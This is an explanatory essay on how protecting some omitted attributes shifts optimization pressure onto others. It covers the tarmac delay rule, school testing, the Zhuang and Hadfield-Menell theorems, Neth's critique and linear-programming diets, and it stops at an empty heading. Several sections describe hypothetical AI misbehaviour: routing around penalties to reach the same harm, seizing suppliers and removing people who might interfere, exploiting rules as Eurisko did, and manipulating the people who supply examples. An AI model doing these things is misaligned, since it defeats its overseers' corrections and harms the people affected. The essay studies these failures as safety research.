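# Protecting some omitted attributes from an optimizer, and the shift of pressure onto the rest

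## What it means to protect some valued attributes and leave others out

Anyone who delegates a task to a person or a machine describes the goal incompletely. A school board asks for higher test scores, and a video site builds a ranking system to maximize watch time, but both care about other things too. When one of these omitted things visibly suffers, people usually add a rule that protects it but not the others, which is partial protection. Protected and unprotected things generally draw on the same limited money, time or attention, so a rule that prevents harm to one may increase harm to the others.

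For example, a US airline in a snowstorm tries to get its planes away at the lowest cost, a goal that leaves out how long passengers sit on planes that have left the gate but cannot take off. During East Coast blizzards in 2006 and 2007, passengers sat on parked planes for up to 11 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Airline tarmac rule leads to more passenger delays, study concludes* (2015). The government responded with the tarmac delay rule of 2010, which requires airlines to give passengers the chance to get off within three hours on a domestic flight or four on an international one. The Department of Transportation can fine an airline up to $27,500 for each passenger it keeps longer.

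Yan, Vaze and colleagues compared flight records from before and after the rule took effect and found that long waits on the tarmac had become much rarer, as its makers intended, but cancellations had risen. A plane that turns back to the gate loses its place in the queue while its crew's permitted working hours run down, so an airline facing the fine may do better to cancel. The passengers then need seats on a later flight. The researchers also used 2007 flight data to estimate what that year's delays would have been under the rule. According to Dartmouth Engineering, they found that each passenger-minute saved on the tarmac added about three passenger-minutes to total delay.

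### The terms

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a mathematical treatment of machines with incomplete goals. The *principal* is the party whose values count, here the travelling public and the department acting for it. The *agent* is the party that optimizes, here the airline. An *attribute* is one aspect of the world that the principal values, whether or not anyone measures it, and it is defined so that more is better. Prompt arrival and freedom from long confinement are both attributes.

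The *proxy objective* is the goal that the agent maximizes, which depends on only some of the attributes. For the airline it is profit. (The department did not assign the airline this goal, as a programmer would assign one to a machine, but there is the same sort of gap between what the agent pursues and what the principal values.) An *unmentioned attribute* is a valued attribute that appears in neither the proxy objective nor any constraint. Before 2010, freedom from confinement and prompt arrival were both nearly unmentioned, since profit depends on them only loosely. The rule added a constraint on confinement but did not cover prompt arrival.

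A *floor* is the lowest level an attribute can reach. Some floors occur naturally, and people add others. A *protection* is a constraint that raises a floor. The three-hour limit is a literal example, but it is less strict than a floor in a mathematical model because an airline can break the limit and pay a penalty. Many real protections also put a price on violations instead of making them impossible.

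A *shared resource* is a limited quantity that several attributes draw on. Here, it is the aircraft, crews, gates and runway slots available on a bad day. *Displacement* is a fall in an unprotected attribute that results from protecting another. Storms cancel flights with or without a rule, so only the additional cancellations caused by the rule, and the delay that follows from them, count as displacement.

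### Where the worry comes from

In AI safety, the usual starting point is a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he replied to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an Edge essay that treats the fear of intelligent machines as a mythology and places the real danger in the devices that software controls. Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who got exactly what they asked for. In the surrounding passage, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he attributes the danger to competence at making decisions,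 combined with a goal that may not match human values.

The reasoning behind the remark is that an agent will give up a little of an omitted variable whenever doing so frees something it can use to raise its score. The objective has no term that counts the loss, so the agent keeps making such trades until something outside the objective stops it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of this, in which unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum values.

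An objective that asks only for ordinary values can still leave one quantity to drive to an extreme. Russell's claim, which he qualified with "often", is much less obvious for such objectives, as the Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* observes. A system that must make as many widgets as possible has a use for every resource in reach, while one that must make exactly 15 could apparently just do its job. The post argues that the modest goal is not safe either. Let *v* be the number of widgets and let the score be −(v − 15)². If chance events disturb production, the expected score is −var(v) − (E(v) − 15)², where E(v) is the average output and var(v) its variance. A sensible production method takes care of the second term, but the system can still raise its expected score by pushing the variance towards zero. Excess capacity, control of suppliers and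 the removal of people who might interfere would all help with that.

The other important word in Russell's sentence is "unconstrained", which suggests constraining the variables that people care about. This might work if all of those variables were constrained, but Russell's sentence would still apply to any left out. His remark leaves open whether it would apply to them more strongly than before.

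Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, described a related problem with adding prohibitions one at a time. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with a machine whose goal is human happiness. At first the machine tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it can also consider giving people heroin, which scores higher. The programmers penalize administering heroin, and the best remaining plan uses cocaine. They penalize the other known drugs, and the best plan is then to invent a new one. In later rounds, the machine's best plan is to use a separate device to give the drug, then to pay humans to give it, then to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily.

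In general form, the machine has an objective Uᵢ at round *i*, and people reject its best available plan, Xᵢ. They add a penalty Pᵢ to exclude that plan, which gives a new objective Uᵢ₊₁. The penalty seems to work until the range of available plans grows. Then the best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ is some Xᵢ₊₁ that resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape the penalty. This can happen even if the objective places no value on heroin itself, because plans similar to Xᵢ rank highly for the same reason Xᵢ did.

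Yudkowsky attached three conditions to this. First, the agent has to be searching for whatever satisfies a criterion, so that blocking one answer sends the search to the next. Second, the domain has to be too rich for anyone to check every plan similar to the banned one. Banning the central square works in tic-tac-toe because a person can check all nine squares and confirm that none of the others is equivalent to it. Third, the designers must lack a full specification of what they value. A chess program does not need endless patches, since its designers can state exactly what winning is. Arbital adds that people behave similarly when they expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of a law, very often replacing a profitable practice that becomes illegal with a similar one that barely complies.

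A real instance comes from a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s, for which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets. The rules required each side to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as the tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers disliked this and, from 1982, made the swap slower. Their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One let a fleet stay agile by sinking its own damaged ship.

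Such problems belong to a wider class called *patch-resistant* problems, which are expected to reappear somewhere else after simple fixes. The label reflects the methods available at the time, and a deeper solution may exist. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested a possible direction. A cleaning robot that has been separately forbidden to break white, blue and red vases might learn from those examples that it should avoid breaking vases in general. Armstrong hoped that enough patches would let a system infer quite different restrictions that nobody had written down, but he left open whether this can be done without the system simply learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

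In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a system built to maximize X, with ad hoc penalties for the bad ways of doing so, looks doomed. They disagreed about which systems people will build. Christiano took the problem as a reason to think nobody sensible would build such a system, and as an argument against giving machines explicitly defined goals at all. Yudkowsky expected that relevant advanced systems would still be maximizing something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers called them.

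Displacement is easy to confuse with the nearest unblocked strategy, in which the same harm returns by a slightly different route. In Yudkowsky's story, people end up drugged either way. An airline would be doing something similar if it opened the cabin door for one minute just before the three-hour mark, purely to restart the clock. Cancelling the flight is displacement, because the confinement does end and the harm shifts to another attribute. A better-drafted rule could stop the airline from restarting the clock this way, but it would not relieve the shortage of crews and runway slots that connects confinement to cancellation.

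### Three questions that people run together

Leaving an attribute out of an objective does not by itself harm it. Harm occurs only when the attribute competes with the proxy objective for a shared resource, and some omitted attributes benefit from the same actions that raise the score. A person who tries to maximize a daily step count has left most of health out of the goal but may well become healthier, at least for a while.

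Finding out whether protecting one attribute makes another worse requires comparing two situations with the same incomplete objective, one with the protection and one without it. A neglected attribute may be in a terrible state for reasons unrelated to the protection. If it was already at its lowest possible value, the protection could not have lowered it further. Evidence that an agent neglects an attribute is therefore not by itself evidence that the protection shifted pressure onto it, although writers on the subject often treat it that way.

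Knowing how much a protection displaced doesn't settle whether it raised total value, because the principal may value what was saved and what was displaced differently. The tarmac rule added three minutes of delay for each minute it saved, which lowers total value if every minute is equally bad. But an hour in a sealed cabin with no end in sight is probably worse than an hour at home waiting for tomorrow's flight, and a principal who thinks it several times worse could accept the exchange. The average rate also gives no extra weight to the 11-hour waits that prompted the rule. Still, the Los Angeles Times reported that the researchers thought changes to the rule could reduce the delays, so someone can approve of the protection without approving of this version.

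Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving every unmentioned attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lays out the argument that maximizing a proxy is bad. One premise is that maximizing the proxy minimizes all the unmentioned features, and another is that it is bad for all of them to be at their minimum. The conclusion requires both premises, and the second needs its own defence.

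### What kinds of evidence there are

Theory can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a harm in every case that meets them, but not whether a particular airline or school meets them. Neth also points out that the basic theorem describes where optimization ends up in the long run, but not how quickly it gets there without extra assumptions about the path. A protection that eventually fails might therefore still work for longer than anyone needs it.

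Controlled experiments are the most direct way to detect displacement. The experimenter gives a protection to some agents but not others and keeps everything else the same, so a difference between the groups has one likely cause. But experiments tend to be short and low-stakes, and the experimenter decides beforehand which attributes to record. They will miss damage to any attribute that nobody thought to record, which is a particular problem for research on omitted attributes.

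Studies of regulated organizations let us observe how people with real stakes and ingenuity respond to rules, but governments rarely assign rules at random, so it is hard to tell what the rules caused. For example, the No Child Left Behind law, in force from 2002, held American schools to account for results in reading and mathematics, and states could choose whether science results counted too. Judson (2013), in *The Relationship Between Time Allocated for Science in Elementary Schools*, sorted the states into three groups by how much they counted science, and used national questionnaires to compare how fourth-grade teachers spent their time. Teachers in all three groups reported spending similar amounts of time on mathematics and reading, but significantly more teachers taught science for at least four hours a week in the states that counted fourth-grade science.

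That is good evidence that counting a subject is correlated with teaching more of it. It is weaker evidence that counting causes the extra teaching, because a state that already cared about science might both count it and teach more of it. The comparison also covers only three subjects, not the full school week, so it can't show where the time for the extra science came from.

The choice of baseline also matters, because a researcher who measures from 2002 would attribute to the law some of a decline that was already under way. *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools*, by the Center on Education Policy (CEP), reports a survey of 349 school districts in which those that had cut science since 2001–02 had cut it by an average of 75 minutes a week. Judson points out that 62% of the districts reported no cut, and that the share of the school week given to science fell from 8.1% to 7.1% between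 1987–88 and 2003–04. Many teachers had avoided the subject before the law existed, and Education Week's *Curriculum Explainer* (2024) dates the narrowing of the curriculum to the 1990s.

The historical record covers the longest periods. In a planned economy such as the Soviet Union's, a historian can follow decades of repairs, each a response to the trouble left by the previous one, and can sometimes read the planners' own reasons for them. No experiment lasts long enough to show this. But historians have no comparable economy that went without the repairs, and many of the Soviet figures came from enterprises whose managers' bonuses depended on those figures.

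## The resource model in which unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

To turn Russell's remark into a theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had to state exactly how attributes compete for a shared resource. In their model, the world has L attributes, and its state, s = (s₁, …, s_L), is a list of numbers giving the level of each. The principal's *true utility*, U(s), measures how good a state is. It is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises while the others stay the same.

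A *cost function*, C(s), represents the limits on what is possible. It is continuous and rises with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. For a budget of 100, for instance, C(s) is total spending minus 100. Each attribute also has a floor bᵢ, so sᵢ can never be less than bᵢ.

The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and increases with each of those J. It has no preference about the unmentioned attributes. From a starting state, the agent changes the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy objective approaches its maximum over all feasible states. The model assumes nothing else about the route.

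### Why everything left out ends at its floor

Theorem 1 states that if an agent's path converges to a state s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in s*. The proof is by contradiction. If an unmentioned attribute were above its floor in s*, the agent could have done better.

1. Suppose that an unmentioned attribute k ends above its floor. Lower it by an amount small enough that it stays above the floor.
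2. Cost rises with every attribute, so this cut takes the cost strictly below zero. The proxy objective stays the same because it doesn't depend on k.
3. Cost is continuous, so the agent can now raise some attribute that the proxy does count, at least slightly, without pushing the cost above zero.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than s*. But s* was supposed to have the highest feasible score, which is a contradiction.

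Neth points out that this argument never uses the true utility. It therefore also applies to a principal who cares only about x but tells the agent to maximize y, believing that the two go together. If x and y compete for the same resource, x still ends at its floor. This is one explanation of why correlations that look reliable disappear once someone optimizes for one of the correlated variables.

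Theorem 1 depends mainly on the assumption about cost. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that the paper did not discuss how much depends on it. The reviewer roughly restated the theorem as saying that if moving in one direction always leaves more to gain in the others, an optimizer will move as far in that direction as it can. This requires that cutting any attribute, from any level, frees something the agent can use. A hospital can save money by cutting nursing hours but not by painting its wards an uglier colour, so a drive to lower costs threatens nursing hours but not the colour of the wards. The theorem also doesn't cover the step counter in the previous section, since walking more does not use up health.

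### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. True utility is the sum of the four attributes. The sum of their squares is capped at 100, and this cap represents users' limited attention and screen space. Let every floor be 0.

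The best feasible state has each attribute at 5, because 4 × 5² = 100, and its true utility is 20. If the proxy objective sums only J attributes, the agent divides the 100 equally among them and leaves the rest at 0. Each counted attribute then reaches 10/√J, so true utility is 10√J. This is 10 for a proxy with one attribute, 14.14 for two and 17.32 for three.

Whether 14.14 is a loss depends on where the system started. A chronological feed might have plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue, say (3, 3, 6, 6) in the order listed above, for a true utility of 18. The squares add up to 90, so an agent that maximizes revenue plus quality can first use the spare 10, raising both to 3.74 and true utility to 19.48. After that it has to take from diversity and well-being. One possible path goes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where true utility peaks at 20 and an evaluator would conclude that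 the proxy was excellent. The path then goes through (7, 7, 1, 1), worth 16, and ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), worth 14.14.

The reason for the turn is easiest to see from what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the true utility gained from a little more of the attribute, divided by what that little more costs. It measures the value of moving one small unit of the resource into the attribute, or the loss from moving it out. In this example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, shifting resources from diversity to revenue gains about 0.167 per unit and loses 0.083. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the gain and the loss are both 0.1. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the gain has shrunk to 0.071 and the loss has grown to 0.5, but the agent continues because its objective includes only the gain.

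The example cannot show an unlimited loss, however. Squares are never negative, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use up attention instead of freeing it. Even if all the floors were −10, the agent would still leave diversity and well-being at 0, and true utility would still end at 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the eventual loss in this example to their second theorem, but it comes from having started in a good state. Neither theorem applies here, because both require a cost that rises with each attribute everywhere, and this cost does so only above zero.

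### How far utility can fall

Neth uses a cost function that does rise everywhere. His example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In the best state, both attributes are about 3.32, for a total utility of about 6.64. The proxy objective is x alone, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty.

With the floor for beauty at 0, the agent cuts y to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 units of the resource for happiness, so x reaches 4.25, and so does true utility. A world that began at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, has lost 1.75.

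If the floor is −10, beauty at its floor takes up only about 0.001 of the budget of 20, and x rises to 4.32. True utility is then −5.68. The lower floor lets the agent destroy 10 more units of beauty for an extra 0.07 of happiness. With a floor of −100, true utility would be about −95.68. Happiness can never pass 4.32 under this budget, so true utility depends almost entirely on beauty's floor.

Theorem 2 identifies the cases in which a low enough floor always makes the loss as large as one likes. It relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness: for every number u, the set of all states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, regardless of the floors, must be compact. In this setting, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. The condition therefore means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has U(s) below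 u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following statement. For any utility level u, however low, any incomplete proxy objective, and any attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that if the floor of k is below B, the agent will eventually bring true utility down to u or lower.

Compactness leads to this because it guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can cut k a little further, if the floor allows it, and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising its proxy score therefore has to end up in states worth less than u.

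Without compactness, some proxies cause no such trouble. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy objective is y. Giving up a unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The agent therefore reaches the best feasible state by driving x to its floor, as Theorem 1 requires. With both floors at 0, that state is worth 10, and if the floor of x drops to −10, it is worth 20. The choice of proxy still matters, because an agent told to maximize x in the same world would do damage.

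### Protections as raised floors

In this model, a protection raises one of the floors bₖ and changes nothing else. The proof of Theorem 1 works for any set of floors, so the theorem still holds for every unmentioned attribute. If the recommender system must keep diversity at 3 or above, an agent that maximizes revenue plus quality will set diversity to exactly 3, and well-being will still end at 0.

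In Theorem 2, the threshold B exists for any single unmentioned attribute, whatever the floors of the others, although B's value may depend on those floors. So when compactness holds, someone could protect every omitted attribute except one and still have no limit on the loss, provided that the last one can fall far enough. Freezing all of the unmentioned attributes would prevent this, but it requires control over all of them.

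None of this implies that the protection made well-being worse. It would have ended at 0 without the rule too.

### Diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three simpler conditions that together guarantee it (Proposition 1).

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
- U and C are both *additively separable*, which means that each is a sum of terms and each term depends on only one attribute.
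- One more unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount η, which is greater than zero.

The first condition, falling sensitivity, holds if extra units of an attribute are worth less and less or cost more and more. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest that Rohin Shah edits, the second condition means that the cost and value of raising an attribute do not depend on the levels of the others.

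The proof concerns a state that moves forever in a straight line from its starting point. If no attribute fell, the cost would grow without limit and the states would soon become infeasible, so at least one attribute has to fall. The rising attributes become steadily less sensitive as they grow, until each unit of resource moved into them adds less than it takes away from the falling ones. From then on, every transfer loses at least a certain amount. Each unit cut from an attribute frees at least η, so the transfers never become negligible and the losses add up without limit.

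A small example meets all three conditions. Let the budget be x + y ≤ 4 and let true utility be (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ), so that an extra unit of either attribute adds more utility when that attribute is scarce. The best state is an even split, with a utility of 1.73. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x pushes y to its floor, which gives a utility of 0.98 if the floor is 0 and about −18 if it is −3. The 3-unit drop in the floor does so much damage because each further cut to y lowers utility more than the one before.

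The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Happiness and beauty break the third condition, since cutting beauty from −9 to −10 frees almost nothing, but they still satisfy compactness. The same NeurIPS reviewer called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption", and it does exclude many ordinary cases. For example, a separable utility function cannot represent the fact that a hospital's safety checklist is worth more when the staff have time to follow it.

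### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of when maximizing a proxy does harm. One reason is that compactness is too weak to guarantee harm. In the happiness and beauty example, suppose the floor is 0 and the world starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Compactness holds and the agent cuts beauty to 0, but the world ends up worth 4.25. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and a real floor may not be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement, but they also write that the outcome will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" whichever attributes the proxy includes, which is true only of worlds with very low floors.

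In another respect compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than some number m, then for u = m the set in the compactness condition contains every state with C(s) ≤ 0. That set is unbounded, and so not compact, because an attribute can fall forever without raising C.

To show why this is a problem, Neth replaces x + y with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all the states in the same order, so the agent behaves the same way and ends in the same corner, and the principal would still rather have stayed at (3, 3). But compactness, which held for the old function, fails for the new one. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to reject unbounded utility, which causes difficulties for decisions under uncertainty.

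Theorem 2 concerns losses without limit, which bounded utility rules out by definition. This reduces compactness to a test for infinite loss, when a principal usually wants to know whether there will be any loss at all. Bounded utility doesn't prevent disaster either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, keep all rewards between −1 and 1 and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, which they set no higher than what an agent could achieve with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent stays above the threshold only if its proxy contains a vast amount of information about the true reward. Their argument uses no attributes or budget, and it assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others (or, in an extension,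 nothing about outcomes outside the same cluster). They also say it remains unclear whether the catastrophes in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, would be easy to avoid.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the agent's final state has every unmentioned attribute at its floor, so under Minimal Balance it cannot maximize true utility.

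The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance because its best state has beauty at 3.32. Neth also gives a case that fails it, in which x uses eight times as much of the resource, so the constraint is 8·2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and both floors remain at 0. The unmentioned attribute x uses so much of the resource and adds so little utility that the best feasible state has x = 0. An agent that maximizes y reaches that state, which is worth 7.17. Compactness holds in this case, so it does not imply Minimal Balance. The bounded version of happiness and beauty shows that Minimal Balance does not imply compactness either.

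Neth supports the condition by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where the proxy represents only some of them. Minimal Balance then requires that the best settlement give something to at least one unrepresented party. This seems a modest requirement when the proxy omits attributes because they are hard to measure, since being hard to measure has no obvious connection to being unimportant.

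An agent that falls short of the best possible world may still improve on the starting state, as the agent that ignores beauty does from (2, 2). *Actual Balance* therefore uses the starting state as its point of comparison. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Theorem 1 then implies that the agent will eventually leave the principal worse off than if it had done nothing.

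Actual Balance holds when the starting state is (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), which is worth only 4. Neth's less abstract example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, and no quantity of worthless papers would be as good as what it produces now, Actual Balance holds and the policy will eventually lead to a worse outcome than the current one. Before then, a slight loss of significance in exchange for many more papers might still be an improvement.

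Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. If the recommender system starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), worth 16, and the proxy is revenue plus quality, the agent finishes in a worse state, worth 14.14. Yet Actual Balance fails for both unmentioned attributes, because a feasible state with no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.77 would be worth 17.32, as would the equivalent state with no well-being. A weaker condition would cover this case: the starting state must be better than every feasible state in which all the unmentioned attributes are at their floors at once.

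The new conditions also require less information about the principal's values. A uniform rescaling or shift of the utility numbers preserves compactness, but squeezing them between 0 and 1 destroyed it in the example above, even though the ranking of the states stayed the same. Actual Balance depends only on that ranking, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Measuring how much is at stake, though, requires the sizes of utility differences to be meaningful. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the gap in utility between the best state and the agent's final state, and *actual proxy loss* as the gap between the starting state and the final one. In the happiness example with a floor of 0, ideal loss is 2.40, which is also the most utility it would be worth giving up to discover the true utility function and maximize it instead. Actual loss is 1.75 if the agent starts from (3, 3) and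 −0.25, a gain, if it starts from (2, 2).

### What the long-run results leave open

These results all concern the long run. Outcomes may improve for a long time first, as in the recommender system's climb to 20, or they may get worse from the start. The model even allows an agent to destroy 100 units of an unmentioned attribute to gain 0.01 of a counted one, because the proxy score still rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such waste with an extra assumption when they study principals who update the proxy over time. The theorems also assume that the agent never stops while a higher score is available, which may not be true of an agent with a fixed target.

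In the model, only the agent causes change. Neth notes that in reality other forces may prevent an agent from driving an attribute to its floor, though it would be unwise to count on them. These forces also make damage harder to diagnose, since a natural disaster or an adversary may be causing the decline a principal sees. The model also leaves out chance. Neth shows that the theorems still apply if each sᵢ is the expected level of an attribute, but this ignores how the attributes vary together. For example, a principal may care whether two hospitals fail on the same day, even if the average failure rate stays the same.

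Finally, the model covers only faulty proxies that omit attributes altogether. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad state if it weights them wrongly. With the floor for beauty at 0, an agent that values beauty but values happiness at least 19 times as much ends up in the same corner as one that ignores beauty.

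## Linear programs and why most variables end at their bounds

Theorem 1 covers only the attributes that a proxy objective leaves out. In many planning problems, most of the attributes that the objective includes also end at their floors. This happens when costs and benefits are proportional to quantity, as in a *linear program*.

A linear program is the problem of choosing quantities to make some total as large or as small as possible within given limits. Every unit of a given quantity adds the same amount to the total and uses the same amount of each limited resource. Each quantity also has a lower bound, often zero.

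Suppose that a school has 30 teacher hours and $600 a week to divide among five subjects, and that its proxy objective is an official rating. Every lesson takes one hour. Materials cost $10 for a lesson in reading or drama, $20 in computing or art, and $30 in science. The rating awards 4 points for each reading lesson, 7 for science, 5 for computing and 3 for art, but none for drama. If r, s, c, a and d are the numbers of lessons, the school has to maximize

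4r + 7s + 5c + 3a

subject to

r + s + c + a + d ≤ 30 (hours),

10r + 30s + 20c + 20a + 10d ≤ 600 (dollars),

with no quantity below 0.

The best plan is 15 reading lessons and 15 science lessons, for 165 points. Drama gets no lessons, as we would expect from Theorem 1. Computing and art get none either, even though the rating counts both and a computing lesson earns more points than a reading lesson. A computing lesson takes one hour and $20 and earns 5 points, while half a reading lesson and half a science lesson together take the same time and money and earn 5.5. Every swap gains the same half point, so the school has no reason to stop before computing reaches zero.

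### Why some optimum is at a corner

We can draw a problem with only two quantities on a graph. In *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, Wallingford and Masters (2025) look for the cheapest mix of black beans and butternut squash that gives a woman enough iron and vitamin A. Each requirement is a straight line on the graph, with the acceptable diets on one side of it. Diets that cost the same also lie on a straight line. As the cost falls, this line slides across the acceptable region without changing its slope, and the last place it touches is a corner. Here the corner is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, at $2.75 a day. If the cost line were parallel to an edge, every diet along that edge would be equally cheap, including those at the corners.

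The textbook chapter *Theory of Linear Programming* proves that, with any number of variables, a linear program has at least one optimal corner if it has a feasible solution and its objective cannot rise without limit. A simplified version of the argument also gives the counting rule.

1. Turn each of the *m* limits into an equation by adding a *slack variable*, which is the amount of that resource left over. Measure every attribute from its floor, so that no variable can go below zero.
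2. Among the optimal plans, pick one with as many variables at zero as possible. Suppose that more than *m* variables are still above zero.
3. Since *m* equations cannot fix the values of more than *m* unknowns, there is some way to change these variables together that keeps every equation true.
4. This change cannot raise the score, because the plan is already optimal. The opposite change cannot raise it either, so both must leave it the same.
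5. Continue in one of these two directions until a variable reaches zero. The new plan is still optimal and has one more zero than the old one, which contradicts step 2.

Some optimal plan therefore has at most *m* attributes above their floors. With five attributes and two resource limits, at least three attributes sit at their floors, as they do in the school. If some of a resource is left over, its slack variable takes one of the *m* places, so fewer attributes can rise above their floors.

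The rule holds for at least one optimal plan, but not necessarily for all of them. If a computing lesson earned exactly 5.5 points, the school could include some computing without losing points, but a plan without it would still be among the best. When attributes have ceilings as well as floors, the rule is that at most *m* of them lie strictly between the two.

### What one more constraint changes

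Someone unhappy with the school's timetable could add a rule. The best plan under each of three possible rules is as follows.

| Added rule | Reading | Science | Computing | Art | Drama | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 165 |
| At least 4 drama lessons | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 149 |
| At least 6 lessons of computing, art and drama combined | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 162 |
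| At most 10 science lessons | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

The drama rule raises the minimum number of drama lessons, and the school provides exactly four. Because there are still only two resource limits, at most two subjects can be above their minimums, and computing and art stay at zero.

The combined-total rule adds a limit, which brings *m* to three and lets at most one more subject rise above its floor. The school fills the whole quota with computing because it loses only half a point per computing lesson, compared with 2.5 for art and 4 for drama. The rule therefore doesn't produce a little of each subject, even if that was its purpose. If the school had already satisfied the rule, adding it would have changed nothing.

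Capping science moves computing off its bound. Science is now at its ceiling, art and drama are at their floors, and only reading and computing lie between their bounds.

### The cheapest adequate diet

A well-known linear program comes from the economist George Stigler, who in 1945 published an estimate of the least a person could spend on a healthy diet. He used the prices of 77 foods and recommended minimums for calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. In this report's terms, the nutrient minimums are protections, low cost is the proxy objective, and taste and variety are unmentioned attributes. Each variable is the amount of one food, so the counting rule limits the number of foods in the diet.

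Stigler had no method for finding the exact answer. Each corner corresponds to one of about 460 billion ways to choose nine variables from 86 (77 foods and nine slack variables). According to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), Stigler shortened the list by dropping foods that some combination of other foods beat in every respect, just as reading and science together beat computing in the school, and then experimented with the rest. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) reports his answer for a man in 1939 as a yearly diet of 370 pounds of wheat flour, 57 cans of evaporated milk, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 285 pounds of dried navy beans, costing $39.93.

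In 1947, George Dantzig developed the *simplex method*, which moves from one corner to a better one until no neighbouring corner improves the total. Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested it on Stigler's data that autumn. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to get an answer of $39.69, only 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

The exact diet also has five foods, with beef liver in place of the evaporated milk. By the figures in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, it only just meets the minimums for calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C. It exceeds the other four, with about 147 grams of protein a day against a minimum of 70. The five foods and four surpluses account for all nine places that the counting rule allows. (The rule can also catch errors. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, points out that nine constraints allow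 at most nine foods, and then lists ten for the exact diet.)

Stigler did not recommend this diet to anyone. The low-cost diets that professional dieticians designed cost two or three times as much, and he attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods.

Adding protections may add only a few foods to the diet. Wallingford and Masters model a diet chosen from 60 foods at a Boston grocery, with 21 lower limits, 16 upper limits and an exact calorie requirement. The cheapest diet has 11 foods for a woman and 8 for a man, in each case the same as the number of binding constraints. The choice of foods can be very sensitive to prices. When the price of fat-free milk doubles, whole milk replaces it completely, although the total cost rises by only one cent a day for the woman and four for the man.

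### Dantzig's own diet

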